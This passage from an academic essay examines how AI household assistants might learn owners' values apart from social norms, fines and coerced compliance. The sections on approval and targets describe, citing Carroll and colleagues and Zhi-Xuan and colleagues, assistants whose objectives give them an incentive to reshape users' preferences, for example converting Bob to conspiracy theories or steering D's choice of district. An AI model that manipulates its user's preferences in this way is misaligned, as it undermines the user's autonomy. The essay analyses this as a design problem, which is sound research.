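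The test is harder to apply to a norm that has shaped the people it burdens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say in judging what is harmful to those most directly affected. For the norm that wives should defer to their husbands, this would mean asking wives, and a wife whom the norm has shaped would approve. The test is stronger if we ask what she would agree to if she had her own income and faced no penalty for refusing. But any answer is a claim about a situation she has never been in, and someone has to defend it.

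Assistants that respect norms could also make bad ones last longer. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* conjectures that populations with established norms tend to maintain them, partly because people who see others comply and disapprove of violations will do the same. If most residents privately dislike sorting but their assistants keep doing it, each resident will see everyone else's sorting continue and may conclude that the others approve. If the residents consent, an assistant could counteract this by telling its owner how many of them would rather stop.

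Treating norms separately doesn't settle how to classify B's guilt. Her guilt is an internalized norm, so the designer can treat it either as part of the norm, which she would leave behind if she moved, or as one of her preferences.

### Learning conduct without a split

Response learning avoids the question of where the guilt belongs. Leibo and colleagues give the fullest theory behind it, though they offer it as an account of people, not a design for household assistants. They model a person as having something like a large language model in her brain. She acts by working out what someone like her would normally do in the circumstances. Their theory includes no numerical reward. A goal such as making money can still guide her, but she has it because it fits the role she is in.

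They accept that incentives affect conduct, and claim only that their own theory fits the facts as well as reward-based theories do, and more simply. The claim about simplicity is open to doubt, since a trained network has a vast number of adjustable weights and Bénabou and Tirole's formula has a handful of terms. Even if their theory does describe people more simply, its simplicity doesn't determine what an assistant should do for them.

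The approach is useful for prediction. Leibo and colleagues recall an old puzzle about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers once expected that writing a reward function to cover such cases would be very hard. A language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to someone, and an engineer can simply tell it to behave like a human janitor. Such an assistant could also predict a good deal about how people treat unenforced rules without working out what any person values.

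Response learning needs records of many people under many combinations of fines, rules and norms, and it relies on new situations resembling the recorded ones. If an assistant has seen A only under the fine, and nobody like her after a repeal, it has no basis for expecting her to stop.

### Coerced compliance

The strongest reason to keep some kind of split is that an assistant without one may keep complying on its owner's behalf after the threat has gone, or where it never applied. Suppose a government punishes its critics, and a woman praises it in every letter she writes. An assistant that has learned from her letters, and from everyone else's, will praise the government in its drafts. This protects her as long as censors read her post. If she then finds a safe way to write to her sister, enforcement removal gives the assistant a reason to ask what she really wants to say, whereas response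 learning does so only if it has seen how people write when censors can't read their letters.

Deleting the censorship law from the assistant's memory might not stop it from flattering the government. In Leibo and colleagues' model, people who recall a rule often enough eventually absorb it into the network that produces their behavior, and the rule would keep guiding them even if someone then removed the original memory. The same could happen in an assistant that learned this way.

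A defender of the norm-based view can reasonably reply that the idea that coerced praise is insincere is also a norm, and one that most societies have. An assistant that had fully learned a society's norms would know that people despise forced flattery and value frankness between sisters. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that a sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour, and they doubt that a society has a single hidden objective on which all its members would agree. In their view, societies hold together because they have ways to manage conflict, and a system that aims at one set of "true" values may impose one group's values on the rest.

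The reply works in a society where the norm against coerced speech has survived. It is weaker where the government has been in power for so long that nobody remembers anything else, or where the assistant learned mostly from public documents. Keeping a split also doesn't require believing in a self untouched by society. The assistant only has to compare two social situations, one with the censors and one without, and society has shaped the woman who writes to her sister in both.

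Enforcement removal has the same blind spot as B here. If the woman has come to feel uneasy whenever she thinks of criticising the government, she will praise it to her sister as well. She will behave the same with and without the censors, so the assistant will record the praise as her own opinion. To discover the mistake, it would have to ask her whether she wants to feel that way.

### When the assistant's approval counts

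Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. If people treat their assistants as a kind of companion, an assistant's "well done" on collection day is also a sanction.

This can spoil the measurements that enforcement removal relies on. Suppose A comes to enjoy her assistant's praise for sorting, which has a weight of 3 for her. After the city lifts the fine, her motive is 2 + 3 = 5, so she keeps sorting. If the assistant treats the city as the only source of pressure, it will conclude that she values sorting at 5, although 3 of that comes from its own praise, which has replaced the fine.

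The designer could have the learner count its own approval as a penalty and vary it as it would the fine. But someone used to praise may take silence as a reproach. It would be better if the assistant never commented on chores, although a decision to sort without asking also suggests that sorting is right.

An assistant may also have an incentive to change what its owner wants. Carroll and colleagues show this with an objective that adds up how satisfied the person is at each moment. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first exposure counts as −100. But it also makes him like them, so each later exposure counts as +100. An assistant that maximises the total over three or more steps will therefore change his preferences.

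Under the same objective, C's assistant would encourage her enthusiasm, because raising the value she places on sorting from 5 to 9 would raise her weekly gain from 1 to 5. B's assistant would try to talk her out of her guilt, which would raise her weekly total from −4 to 0. B would be grateful if she wanted to lose the guilt, but the assistant's incentive would be just as strong if she thought the guilt was a proper response to a real duty.

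Making an assistant plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives, but not all, because the rewards of influencing people often come later. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and erodes trust later, so a recommender system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further may not. Carroll and colleagues argue that real recommender systems trained on clicks have an objective similar to the one that converts Bob. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. Most people would welcome this change, which is the opposite of what happened to Bob, but it shows that a system can change someone's beliefs in a few minutes.

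Carroll and colleagues note that the influence in their example can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. The formal description of a person's possible wants doesn't distinguish manipulation from education, so the designer has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable before choosing an objective.

### Choosing a target for each job

A city that wants to predict how many households will sort after a repeal does not need to know what anyone truly values. Response learning suits this task best if other cities have made similar changes. If none has, as with Danish car taxes, there are no responses to learn from, and the simple additive split is a sensible starting point. The split's errors will probably be small for the average resident.

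An assistant that acts for one person needs to know what she wants it to pursue, so endorsement is the natural target. Conduct without enforcement is useful evidence of what she wants, especially for someone like A, whose motives nobody needs to question. Restoration is most useful for finding questions to ask. If a record shows that D once sorted unprompted, the assistant has good reason to ask her before cancelling the collection, but little reason to overrule her answer.

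The assistant should also be careful with choices that would change what its owner values, such as D's choice between a district with fines and one without. If the fine's effect on her is reversible, an assistant that adds up her rewards wherever she lives would steer her away from the district with fines, even if she would rather live there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a general form of this problem, in which a system whose reward depends on the context tries to move its user into contexts that are easier to satisfy. One remedy they discuss is to let the system rank outcomes within a context but not across contexts. D's assistant would then run her household well in either district and leave the choice between them to her.

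None of the five targets measures welfare. An economist who wants to know whether the sorting rule is good for B has to count her guilt as a harm, even if it isn't one of her values, along with the effort she spends avoiding it. Enforcement removal can be especially misleading here because it leaves out the fine, which is a real cost to anyone who pays it, and records a value of 5 for B when she has only guilt that she would like to be rid of. Asking people how they feel, as well as observing what they choose, comes closer to answering the economist's question.

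An assistant that has to behave acceptably among other people needs to learn norms separately from its owner's values, because those values may give it no reason to keep a rule that protects everyone else. A's personal assistant has to do this as well as serve her. If it stopped sorting her rubbish, A would be better off by 2 a week and the other 1,000 households would be worse off by 10 between them. A human housekeeper would probably mention the rule and then do as A asked, which seems acceptable for a single household. It is less clearly acceptable if one company's assistants run half the homes in the city, since the same design choice would then determine whether the city sorts its rubbish.
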